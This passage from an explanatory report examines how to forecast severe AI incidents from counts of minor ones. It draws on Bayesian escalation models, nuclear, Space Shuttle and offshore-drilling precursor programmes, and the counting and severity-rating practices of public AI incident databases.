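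Yi and Bier's later paper, *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, uses joint priors that allow counts of minor incidents to inform estimates of the severe rate. A copula joins two separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence. The forecaster could use one to link a gamma prior for the severe rate with another for the non-severe rate. Yi and Bier tried the method on hypothetical data, so the forecaster would still have to decide how strong the link should be.

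Theory can sometimes link the rate of minor incidents to the rate of severe ones. Gelman (2019), in *Estimating treatment effects on rates of rare events using precursor data*, discusses his 1998 paper with Gary King on the chance that a single vote decides an election. There have been too few American presidential elections to estimate that chance directly, so they estimated the probability of a more common precursor from past results and used a model to get from there to a decisive vote. This works well for votes because the step from the precursor to a decisive vote is mostly arithmetic. The step from an AI agent deleting a test folder to the same agent deleting a hospital's records is harder to model. For driverless cars, the share of human drivers' crashes that injure someone is a possible substitute for a model.

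### When the incident rate changes

Minor counts can also help a forecaster who has no outside knowledge of p, if the incident rate changes and p does not. Suppose the developer releases a new model after the 24 months, and 30 incidents, none of them severe, occur in the next six months. That is twice the old rate. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of 30 or more incidents in six months would have been about 1 in 2,400, so the forecaster can be confident that the rate has risen.

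With severe incidents alone, it would have taken years to detect a doubling in their rate. If they occur once every 24 months on average, the probability of seeing none in six months is 78%. If they occur twice as often, it is still 61%.

The first 24 months now provide the evidence about p that was missing before. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on p, updated on both periods, and a separate flat prior on the new incident rate give about a 54% chance of a severe incident in the following 12 months. Using only the severe incidents, one in 30 months, would give 40%.

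The gap between 54% and 40% depends on the assumption that the new model's incidents escalate as often as the old model's did. If incidents doubled because many more people now use the model for homework, p has probably fallen and 54% is too high.

### Pooling records from several systems

The outside evidence about p can also come from other systems of the same kind. Merging all their records would mean assuming that every system has the same p. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each system instead has its own p, drawn from a common distribution that the forecaster estimates from all the records together. Statisticians call the priors on that distribution's parameters hyper-priors.

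Suppose the records of many other developers show escalation probabilities that average 1%, with a standard deviation between developers of 0.7 percentage points. The beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is almost exactly Beta(2, 198). This is the prior under which minor incidents did change the forecast, and here it would be based on those developers' records.

Other developers' records can provide only as much information as about 200 incidents from the developer being forecast, however many developers join the pool, because the forecaster still doesn't know how this developer differs from the rest. If the spread between developers were twice as wide, the limit would be about 50 incidents.

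Much of the work on pooling concerns offshore drilling. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. The commission that followed had to find ways to prevent future spills, but there had been few large ones to learn from, as Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011) point out in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*. Less severe events are more common, including kicks, in which fluid from the rock enters the well, and failures of the blowout preventer, the valve assembly meant to seal a well in an emergency.

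Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, applied a hierarchical model and a conventional Bayesian one to the Deepwater Horizon case. They found that the hierarchical model made fuller use of sparse and indirect data, could represent differences between data sources, and responded more strongly to changes in the precursor data. They count the stronger response as an advantage, but it is one only if precursors predict severe accidents well enough to justify it. A forecaster can make the severe forecast respond to minor counts, or not, by choosing a different prior. One accident is too little evidence to show whether the stronger response is justified.

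In *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014) linked accidents and near accidents through a multinomial distribution, which describes how a given number of events divides among categories. They applied the method to offshore blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, and reported that it outperformed conventional approaches. The multinomial distribution extends the part of the escalation model that contains p to more than two outcomes. If the number of events is fixed, more near accidents leave room for fewer accidents. To forecast the number of blowouts per year, an analyst must also estimate how often events occur, and the effect of near accidents on that forecast again depends on how the priors for the two parts of the model compare.

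El-Gheriani (2017) points out in *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties*, a thesis that Khan supervised, that earlier counts of blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico, including those Yang and colleagues used, contain blowouts caused by ship collisions, storms and hurricanes. Most of the precursor data came from different regions, types of well and stages of work. A hierarchical model can allow for differences between wells in how often a kick becomes a blowout, but a blowout caused by a hurricane did not begin as a kick, so including it makes kicks look more dangerous than they are.

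Later offshore studies extended the method. In *Risk assessment of rare events*, Yang, Khan and colleagues (2015) used information theory to find the most informative precursor, from which they estimated both the likelihood and severity of an accident. In a dissertation on the American outer continental shelf, Halim (2019) first pooled incidents from the whole area and then added near misses from a single facility. Failures involving design flaws or inadequate job safety analysis became less frequent over time, while most other contributors got worse. Incidents pooled over many years may therefore give a poor estimate of current failure rates, even in an established industry.

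Gelman recommends a similar approach for studies of home visits to families with young children. Outcomes such as cot death are so rare that a study may record none, so researchers use proxies instead. The correspondent who raised the question says these proxies have little evidence behind them. Gelman suggests using informative priors to model many outcomes and precursors jointly, and trying the method on simulated data first. AI developers could pool their records in the same way, but only if they define and grade incidents alike. Otherwise, differences in p between developers would largely reflect differences in what they count.

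### When no severe incident has happened yet

If the record contains no severe incident, the forecast depends even more on the prior. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional starting point, estimates the probability of success in the next trial as (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. The rule follows from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. If none of the developer's 60 incidents had been severe, the rule would give the next one a 1 in 62 chance (1.6%) of being severe.

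The rule is harder to apply to time, because time has no natural division into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Likewise, after two years without a severe incident, the developer would put the chance of one in the next year at 25% if a trial is a year and 32% if a trial is a month.

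Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to divide time ever more finely and take the limit. With no events in a period T, the probability of none in a further period t is then (1 + t/T)^−1, which gives the developer a 33% chance of a severe incident in the next year. For S events in a fixed period, they recommend

P(no event by t) = (1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

This is the forecast from the independence result with c = 1 and b = 0.

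The developer could also treat each incident as a trial, with a uniform prior for p, the probability that an incident is severe. After 60 incidents without a severe one, and with 30 more expected next year, the chance that at least one of the 30 is severe is 30/91, or 33%. With 600 past incidents and 300 expected, it is 300/901, also 33%. Under this prior, counting more minor incidents has the same effect on the forecast as dividing the same two years into smaller units.

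Sevilla and Erdil make an exception for records that start with an event. If a developer began keeping a log because of a severe incident, that incident would be in the record whatever the rate of severe incidents was, so it is not evidence about the rate. Under their rule, one severe incident in 24 months normally implies a 56% chance of another within a year, but the chance is 33% if the log began because of that incident.

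The main criticism of Laplace's rule is that it overstates the chance of unprecedented events. Before any data arrive, it gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. If each year counts as a trial, a newly opened bridge would have a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their version has the same fault, because it also adds an imaginary success, and they warn against using it where there are good reasons to expect a long wait before the first event. The developer has recorded no severe incidents, so the imaginary one is the only one in its forecast. Replacing it with half an incident, by setting c to 0.5, lowers the forecast for the next year from 33% to 18%.

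A better prior uses what people already know. Sevilla and Erdil describe Tom Davidson's approach, which sets the probability for the first trial from comparable cases and then updates it with the data. Suppose that 2% of comparable products had a severe incident in their first year. If the prior counts as one imaginary success in 50 trials, it is Beta(1, 49), and after two quiet years the chance for the third is 1 in 52, or 1.9%, instead of 25%. The developer's own record has hardly changed this figure, which comes almost entirely from the choice of comparable products. For a new kind of AI system, people can reasonably disagree about that choice.

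The same criticism applies to vague priors for p. Both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) imply that the first incident has an even chance of being severe, which hardly any developer would believe. Most forecasters therefore know something about p, and once they include it in the prior, minor incidents affect the forecast again. With a Beta(2, 198) prior and no severe incidents in 24 months, the forecast chance of at least one severe incident in the next year is 20% after 60 incidents and 47% after 600. The higher figure is only as reliable as the evidence for the prior, which assumes that about one incident in a hundred is severe.

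### Near misses without a catastrophe

Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, argues that each near miss should lower the estimated chance that the next dangerous event ends in catastrophe. People often draw the opposite conclusion and take a long series of near misses as a sign that luck is about to run out. Grilo compares two hypotheses, that half of high-risk years end in catastrophe and that 5% do. Twenty high-risk years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely under the second hypothesis.

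The overall risk can still rise, because the near misses also show that dangerous years are common. Grilo uses rules like Laplace's to estimate the chance that the next year is dangerous and the chance that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe, then multiplies the two. After 20 years with no catastrophes and no near misses, these chances are 1/22 and 1/2, so the overall risk is 2.3%. If five of the 20 years had a near miss, the chances are 6/22 and 1/7, and the risk is 3.9%. If all 20 did, the risk is 4.3%.

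The near misses nearly double the risk, but the increase comes from the priors. The product is proportional to (1 + N)/(2 + N), where N is the number of years with near misses. This is the second fraction in the formula for the mean severe rate, with a = 1 and c + d = 2. If the two priors had contained the same number of imaginary dangerous years, the near misses would not have changed the overall risk.

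*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* argues that nuclear war was very likely during the Cold War and that we avoided it by luck. It borrows a ratio of about 100 close calls per actual event from other fields and assumes that the Cold War had many more close calls than we know of. If there were 200, each with exactly a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war was 13%. But this calculation assumes that the 1% is known and needs no updating. A forecaster who starts from Beta(2, 198), which also has a mean of 1%, would lower the estimate to 0.5% after 200 close calls without a war. The disagreement is about how well a ratio from other fields applies to nuclear weapons, and a forecaster who is very sure that it applies can reasonably remain alarmed.

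Grilo adds that many near misses without a catastrophe suggest that the events were not very close to catastrophe. A developer who reports 500 near misses and no severe incident may have excellent safeguards, or may be using the term for events that were never close to causing harm. The count is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking how many safeguards were still working when each event stopped.

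## How have precursor forecasts fared in other industries?

Since 1979, American nuclear regulators have checked which safeguards were still working after each serious reactor event. Their programme is the best-established attempt to estimate the risk of severe accidents from lesser events. The evidence from workplace safety, spaceflight and offshore drilling is more mixed.

### How nuclear regulators weigh each event

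The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program a few months after the partial core melt at Three Mile Island in March 1979. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the NRC was following the advice of a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study and wanted more use of operating data. The escalation model uses the same escalation probability, p, for every incident, but the NRC's analysts calculate a separate one for each event. They find the event's place in an event tree, mark what failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

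Cooke and colleagues give an example from the Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois, where three of the four sensors that should have triggered a shutdown at low water level had failed. The fault lasted 360 hours. Conditions that call for such a shutdown arise about 0.56 times a year, so the chance of their arising during the fault was 0.56 × 360/8,760, or 0.023. The core would then have suffered damage if the operator missed the low level (probability 0.005), or if the operator noticed it but the emergency condenser failed to cool the core (0.995 × 0.005). The probability for the whole event is therefore

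0.023 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.00023

or about 1 in 4,400.

At Dresden the equipment was faulty, but nothing happened that required it to work. In such cases the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021) do the same in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* for a backup cooling pump that is out of order for a month. Their model gives 7.4 core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years without the pump and 3.9 with it, so the month adds a risk of about 3 in a million. They calculate a much higher chance of core damage, 1 in 770, for a plant that loses its outside power supply and then one of its two emergency generators.

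The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if that probability is at least one in a thousand. The pump failure and the power loss would each add one to a count of precursors, although the power loss is about 450 times as dangerous.

When analysts add up these probabilities, a few events can dominate the total. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, about 3% of the count, account for about 65% of the total risk.

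Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the overall number of precursors or the total risk, and takes this as a sign that oversight remains effective. The lack of a trend in total risk is weak evidence for this, because total risk depends so heavily on two events that it could double or halve without producing a significant trend.

### Early estimates and later experience

Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 for the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They examined 529 in detail and selected 169 as precursors. From these, they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, so their estimate was 34 to 90 times as high.

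The two studies agreed much more closely on the individual steps. Many of their figures for how often things go wrong, and how often safeguards then fail, were within a factor of ten of each other. But differences multiply along a chain of failures. If each of three steps is four times as likely as in the earlier study, the accident is 64 times as likely.

Three Mile Island alone contributed about half of the 1982 estimate. According to the report's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low or up to a hundred times too high, judging by that one accident.

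The programme then analysed 1980 and 1981 in the same way. Sattison gives the result as 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, compared with 2.3 for the earlier period. Leaving out Three Mile Island would halve the earlier figure, but the fall would still be about sevenfold. Sattison describes the number of precursors as roughly the same each year, but his totals, 169 in the previous eleven years and 58 in these two, imply that the yearly number nearly doubled, probably in part because more reactors were running. He attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer linked failures. In the terms of the escalation model, p had fallen, which a count of precursors alone would not have shown.

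No American commercial reactor has suffered severe core damage since Three Mile Island. Around a hundred reactors have been running for most of that time, for a total of more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the rate estimated for the 1970s, about nine accidents would have been expected over that period. At the rate estimated for 1980–81, the expected number is 0.6, and the chance of seeing none is slightly better than even.

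The 1980–81 estimate has therefore held up, although a rate ten times lower would fit the record just as well. The 1970s estimate may have been right about the 1970s, but it would have been a poor forecast, because the industry changed its equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. Minarick and Kukielka expected those changes to lower the rate considerably. Later estimates are harder to compare because the NRC kept revising its selection criteria and plant models. Sattison warns against using the reports to judge overall trends in risk.

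### The ETH Zurich study of 1,250 events

*The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* classifies 1,250 events at reactors around the world by origin, chain of failures and contributing causes. Of these, 52% began outside the "nuclear island", the part of the plant that contains the reactor and its main safety systems. Human and organisational factors contributed about as much as technical ones. The events most often affected emergency power and emergency core cooling, safeguards that a plant depends on when something else has gone wrong.

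The group then used its generic plant models to estimate how close such events had come to core damage. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, or causes outside the system. This category may not match "outside the nuclear island" exactly, but the gap between 52% of events and 95% of risk again suggests that counts can be a poor guide to danger. Ayoub and Sornette calculate that new designs that address these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors, so their forecast would take centuries to check.

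Ayoub and Sornette also found that precursor severities follow a Pareto distribution, in which events become rarer at a steady rate as severity increases. The exceptions are the largest events, which form a separate group that they call "dragon kings". *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) had already reported evidence that the largest nuclear accidents differ statistically from smaller ones. If so, a forecaster who extends the curve for ordinary events will underestimate the worst ones.

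There have been only a handful of very large nuclear accidents, which is not much evidence that they form a separate group. But engineering models may have a similar bias. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the losses predicted by plant safety analyses with the historical record and found that the analyses largely underestimated actual losses.

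### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurance company Travelers, based his 300:29:1 triangle on accident records. In the triangle, 330 similar accidents to the same worker include 300 that cause no injury, 29 that cause minor injuries and 1 that causes a major injury. About 9% of accidents therefore injure the worker, and about 3% of those injuries are major. The figure of 300 is probably the least reliable, because employers had little reason to record accidents that hurt nobody.

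Mauro, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality*, claim scientific support for the triangle. They took 902,160 injuries from American private industry in 2015, each of which had cost at least one day of work, and measured severity by the number of days lost. They then fitted a power law to the number of injuries N that cost x days:

N(x) = a × x^(−k)

The fit explained more than 90% of the variation in each of 28 labour categories, and k was usually close to 1. Mauro and colleagues infer that minor and severe accidents have a common cause, and that reducing minor accidents will therefore reduce deaths.

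Their data do not show this. Each fit has only six points, and a mixture of unrelated kinds of injury can produce a similar curve. The data cover a single year, so they cannot show whether severe injuries fall when minor ones do. Mauro and colleagues cite Anderson and Denkl's objection that the triangle holds for aggregate data but not for individual activities, and reply that the power law fits every category, including mining. But a category as broad as mining is itself an aggregate of many activities.

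The ratio also varies between industries. In mining, k is 0.76, which implies about 13 one-day injuries for every 30-day injury. In arts, entertainment and recreation, k is 1.15, which implies about 50. A forecaster who used the wrong industry's ratio could be off by a factor of nearly four.

The biggest problem for forecasting is that the study leaves out the most severe cases. It includes no deaths, and the fit excludes absences of 31 days or more, which make up 29% of the total. For service jobs, where k is about 1.02, extending the power law without limit would predict millions of these longer absences, but 188,190 were recorded. The power law must therefore stop holding somewhere among the severe injuries, and we can't tell where from a fit to the milder ones.

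Changes over time provide a better test. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2009 and 2019, a drop of 22%. The rate of fatal injuries, which the Bureau measures for all workers, was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. Employers may have prevented the kinds of injury that rarely kill, or they may have recorded a smaller share of minor injuries. In either case, a forecaster who relied on a fixed ratio of deaths to recorded injuries would have predicted a fall in the death rate that did not happen.

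### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the risk from the Space Shuttle's heat shield depended on which precursor analysts used. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a study of the shield's tiles that Paté-Cornell and a student completed in 1990. They used data from the first 33 flights, including the discovery during maintenance that some tiles were poorly glued, and estimated that tile failure would destroy a Shuttle about once in 1,000 flights.

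NASA thought the estimate was too high, and a contractor repeated the analysis using tiles lost in flight as the precursor. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000. Poorly glued tiles were a better precursor because they showed weakness before any tile fell off.

In 2003, insulating foam from the external fuel tank punctured the left wing of the Shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The 1990 study had warned about foam striking the tiles. But the foam in 2003 seems to have hit a reinforced carbon panel on the edge of the wing, a part of the heat shield that Paté-Cornell says she had generally not examined.

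An engineering model can only include the causes that its builders have thought of. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, cite a NASA comparison of the Shuttle's known risk with its total risk. Early in the programme, NASA's risk model had identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. They propose estimating the missing part. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

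P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known))

The total risk of failure, including from unknown causes, has to be estimated from experience with similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli note that even the most reliable launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches. If a new rocket were similarly reliable and its known causes of failure added up to a risk of 1 in 1,000 per launch, unknown causes would add about 1 in 250, four times as much. The NRC's calculations can also leave out unknown causes, because an event's probability covers only the paths in the event tree. A simple count of incidents can include causes that nobody has modelled, if those causes have already produced incidents.

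NASA later adapted the NRC's method. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, by Maggio, Groen and colleagues, describes three trial sessions between November 2007 and April 2009 in which experts assessed more than 150 Shuttle anomalies. They graded how likely each fault was to lead to a serious failure, and how likely that failure was to have severe consequences. An escalation model has the same steps, but here the experts judged the likelihoods instead of estimating them from counts. They also considered whether the same fault could occur elsewhere on the spacecraft with worse results.

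NASA's rules for evidence conflict with the escalation model. Experts could cite past flights to show that a failure was possible, but not to show that it would not happen. In the escalation model, every harmless incident lowers the estimate of p. Maggio and colleagues feared that this kind of reasoning would lead people to accept faults as normal. The model's estimate is correct if future faults resemble past ones, but that is a large assumption for a spacecraft, since harmless foam strikes on tiles provide little evidence about a strike on the edge of the wing.

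In the first two sessions, the experts sent 20% of the anomalies that had passed initial screening on to formal risk modelling. In the third session they sent 5%, partly because astronauts could by then inspect and repair damaged tiles in orbit. The repairs were still unproven, so the experts recommended that NASA keep monitoring tile damage. The Shuttle retired two years later, which left little time to find out whether the grades were right.

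### The offshore drilling proposal

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, Cooke and colleagues, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, proposed a version of the NRC's programme for offshore drilling. Their basic event tree starts with the failure of a barrier inside the well, such as the cement. A disaster follows if the crew's tests fail to detect the problem and the blowout preventer then fails. The proposal has no forecasts to check, but the earlier blowouts they discuss show what such a programme might have found.

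American offshore wells had 126 blowouts between 1971 and 2006, none close to Deepwater Horizon in severity. Of these, 83 ended because sediment sealed the well or the gas ran out. A 2007 article on the later part of this record, which Cooke and colleagues cite, was titled *Absence of Fatalities in Blowouts Encouraging*. Under the escalation model, 126 blowouts without a catastrophe would also count as good news. Analyzing each event would have meant asking what would otherwise have stopped the flow in those 83 cases, and whether it would have worked in deep water.

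The record also contained a more specific warning. Cementing problems contributed to 26% of blowouts from 1971 to 1991 and 46% from 1992 to 2006. The share rose because other parts of the work had become safer and cementing had not. BP's investigation of Deepwater Horizon listed the cement barrier's failure as its first finding.

This statistic is easy to pick out in hindsight. *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures* (2015) points out that people sometimes recognise the warning signs only after an accident, and that there is too much operating experience to review all of it. Analysts can use an event tree to decide in advance which failures to look for.

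Regulators already had a severity index for comparing operators, based on injuries, property damage and other factors. Cooke and colleagues argue that the index could not show which operators were most likely to have a large spill, because a worker's fall from a platform may have nothing to do with control of the well. Ranking operators by such an index relies on Heinrich's assumption that different kinds of accident rise and fall together.

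### Why the method worked best for reactors

By law, American nuclear plants must report every failure of a safety function. The NRC has permanent inspectors at each plant and can impose severe penalties, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Offshore inspectors, by contrast, learned of many equipment faults only when they read an operator's logs once a year. Cooke and colleagues note that operators could be penalized for what the logs contained, which discouraged them from recording faults they found by accident.

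Incomplete reports can still be useful if the share of cases reported is known. Paté-Cornell used anonymous reports from Australian anaesthetists, which included 80 cases of a disconnected breathing circuit. She assumed that anaesthetists reported 10% of such cases, which implies about 800 in all, or 7.2 per 10,000 operations. If they reported only 5%, the true rate would be twice as high, and it is impossible to tell from the reports alone which figure is right.

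That calculation also requires the number of operations. Exposure is easy to measure for nuclear reactors, because the United States has about a hundred and the NRC knows when each is running. It is harder to measure for offshore oil. The Gulf of Mexico had some 3,400 active platforms when Cooke and colleagues wrote, and drilling a deep exploratory well carries a different risk from pumping oil out of an old one, which counting both as platform-years would hide.

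The NRC can also test parts of its model of how incidents escalate without waiting for an accident. Plants regularly start their backup pumps and generators, so analysts can divide failures by attempts to estimate how often the equipment fails. They have much less evidence about how operators behave in an emergency, or about faults that disable several safeguards at once, so they rely more on judgement for these. An AI developer could test its permission checks and backups in the same way, but it would also have to test whether the faults that get past a check also tend to damage the backup.

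## What do the records of AI incidents count?

No reporting law like the one for American nuclear plants covers most AI systems, so counts of AI incidents depend mainly on the news. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database from reports that people submit, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in the world's press. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the entries in the AI Incident Database and collects no incidents of its own.

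### What the databases treat as one incident

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. An allegation is enough because the editors do not rule on every factual claim. Each entry covers a specific event or "traceable episode", and the editors attach all the reports about it to that entry. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, so an analyst who counted reports would have got more than four times as many. By November 2026 it had about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

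One entry can cover a single victim or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, presumably because three entries combined many cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. An entry that summarises thousands of conversations cannot count as a single incident in the escalation model.

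The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. Software groups news articles about the same event. Language models then decide whether the event is an incident, a hazard or neither, and another model assigns a severity after reading three of the articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the number of incidents and hazards found per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's main listing shows each entry's type of harm but not its severity level, so a forecaster can't get nested counts by severity from it.

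The OECD's hazards include near misses, but also many other events. Of 17 entries dated November 12, 2026, eight were hazards, including a new Israeli cruise missile, a funding round for a drone software company, and a Federal Reserve governor's speech about jobs. None of these three nearly harmed anyone, so a forecaster who wants near misses would have to separate them from the other hazards.

The monitor also counts some occurrences more than once. Two of the hazards from November 12 concern smart glasses and suspected cheating in South Korea's tax accountant exam. One of the incidents is a lawsuit over earlier cyberattacks, which the monitor may already have counted. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A severe incident that stays in the news for months can therefore be counted several times,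 while a minor one covered for only a day is counted once. This would make severe incidents look more common than they are.

### Ten harm scores for one incident

The AI Incident Database's severity ratings cover only some of its incidents. An older scheme rates 19 incidents as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. It counts potential as well as actual harm, so "severe" includes cases in which a few people were almost killed. A newer scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology covered 214 incidents by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

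The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers the whole database because a language model assigns the ratings. The company Arcola AI built and runs the system. The model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The first version had ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first lists the harms in the reports and then rates them from that list alone, because commentary in the reports had led to errors.

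Level 1 also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed a June 2026 export of the tracker with 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and 10 at level 5. Those 10 are 0.7% of all the incidents, but most of the incidents at level 1 probably had nothing to do with money. At most 332 incidents were rated above level 1, and the 10 are at least 3% of those. The escalation probability for financial incidents depends on how many of the 1,166 caused a small loss, which the ratings do not show.

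Within one category, the ratings are easy to turn into nested counts. The ten categories are harder to combine, because an accident that kills people and destroys property can be severe in two of them, and adding up the severe incidents from each category would count it twice. The export used by Giudici and colleagues has three ratings per category, for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so each incident has 30 scores.

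One simple solution, used in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, is to grade each incident by its highest rating in any category. Each incident then has one grade, and the count at or above any grade includes every incident with a higher grade. But Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same in different categories, so a "severe" incident may be a death or a breach of privacy. A forecaster interested in deaths should use only the physical category.

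Taking the highest of many ratings also makes a false severe grade more likely. If the model wrongly rated an incident severe 0.5% of the time in each category, and these errors were independent, 4.9% of incidents would have at least one false severe rating with ten categories, and 6.3% with 13. If only 1% of incidents were really severe, most of those graded severe would be mistakes. The switch from ten categories to 13 could have raised the severe count even if the incidents themselves had not changed.

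Mylius's spot-checks in 2025 suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says, based on a study still to be published, that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That may be accurate enough to count incidents at common severity levels but not at rare ones. For example, if the model wrongly raised just 0.7% of the other incidents to level 5 for financial harm, the number of incidents at that level would double.

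A forecaster can correct for such errors by checking a sample by hand. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, did this for 6,639 incidents that language models had sorted into types of security risk. For some types 93% of the incidents belonged there, and for one type only 13% did. The basic correction is

true count ≈ labelled count × share of labels that are right / share of true cases found

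If six of the ten incidents the model put at level 5 belonged there, and those six were half of the true cases, the corrected count would be 6/0.5, or 12. Checking ten incidents is quick, but finding out how many the model missed means searching the other 1,488.

### How the database compares with mandatory reports

Even perfect ratings would not help if the database missed most of what happens. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested this for autonomous vehicles, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The study compared 85 months of these reports with the AI Incident Database. (It dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.)

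The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

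The study then sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". It applied the same rules to both series, using the level of incidents and the recent trend. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

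kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This figure makes the database look slightly worse than it should. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could not agree in those 46. Even if they had agreed in all 39 other months, kappa would have been only about 0.4. But they agreed in just 13 of the 39, which is still poor.

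The AI Incident Database can be misleading. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the average number of incidents in the database rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. A forecaster using the database would have had no sign that Cruise had suspended its cars.

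The researchers conclude that experts can learn more from reading the database's reports than from applying statistics to the counts. From the reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the main changes in risk. They already knew the industry's history, so this was not a hard test. They also applied their statistical method to 296 deepfake incidents and found a lasting rise from March 2022, but there is no mandatory record of deepfakes to check that against.

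The severity ratings were no more reliable than the trends, because the study took them from a field for impact on national security. As a result, 96% of the 75 vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor and none severe, despite the fatal crashes. Two of the three "substantial" incidents were not collisions. In one, the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires, and the other concerned allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its self-driving software. The 4% escalation probability from these ratings is therefore the chance of a substantial effect on national security, not of a serious injury. The upward trend in the severity-weighted series has the same flaw.

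California's record contains 793 collision reports. Even if all 75 incidents in the database had been California collisions from the same years, the database would have recorded fewer than one in ten of the collisions reported there.

### Reporting bias

Journalists are much more likely to cover a death than a dented bumper. Suppose that 10,000 incidents happen, that 1% of them are severe, and that the reporting probability (the chance that an incident enters the record) is 90% for severe incidents and 5% for minor ones.

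| | Happened | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 100 | 90 |
| Minor incidents | 9,900 | 495 |
| All incidents | 10,000 | 585 |
| Share severe | 1% | 15.4% |

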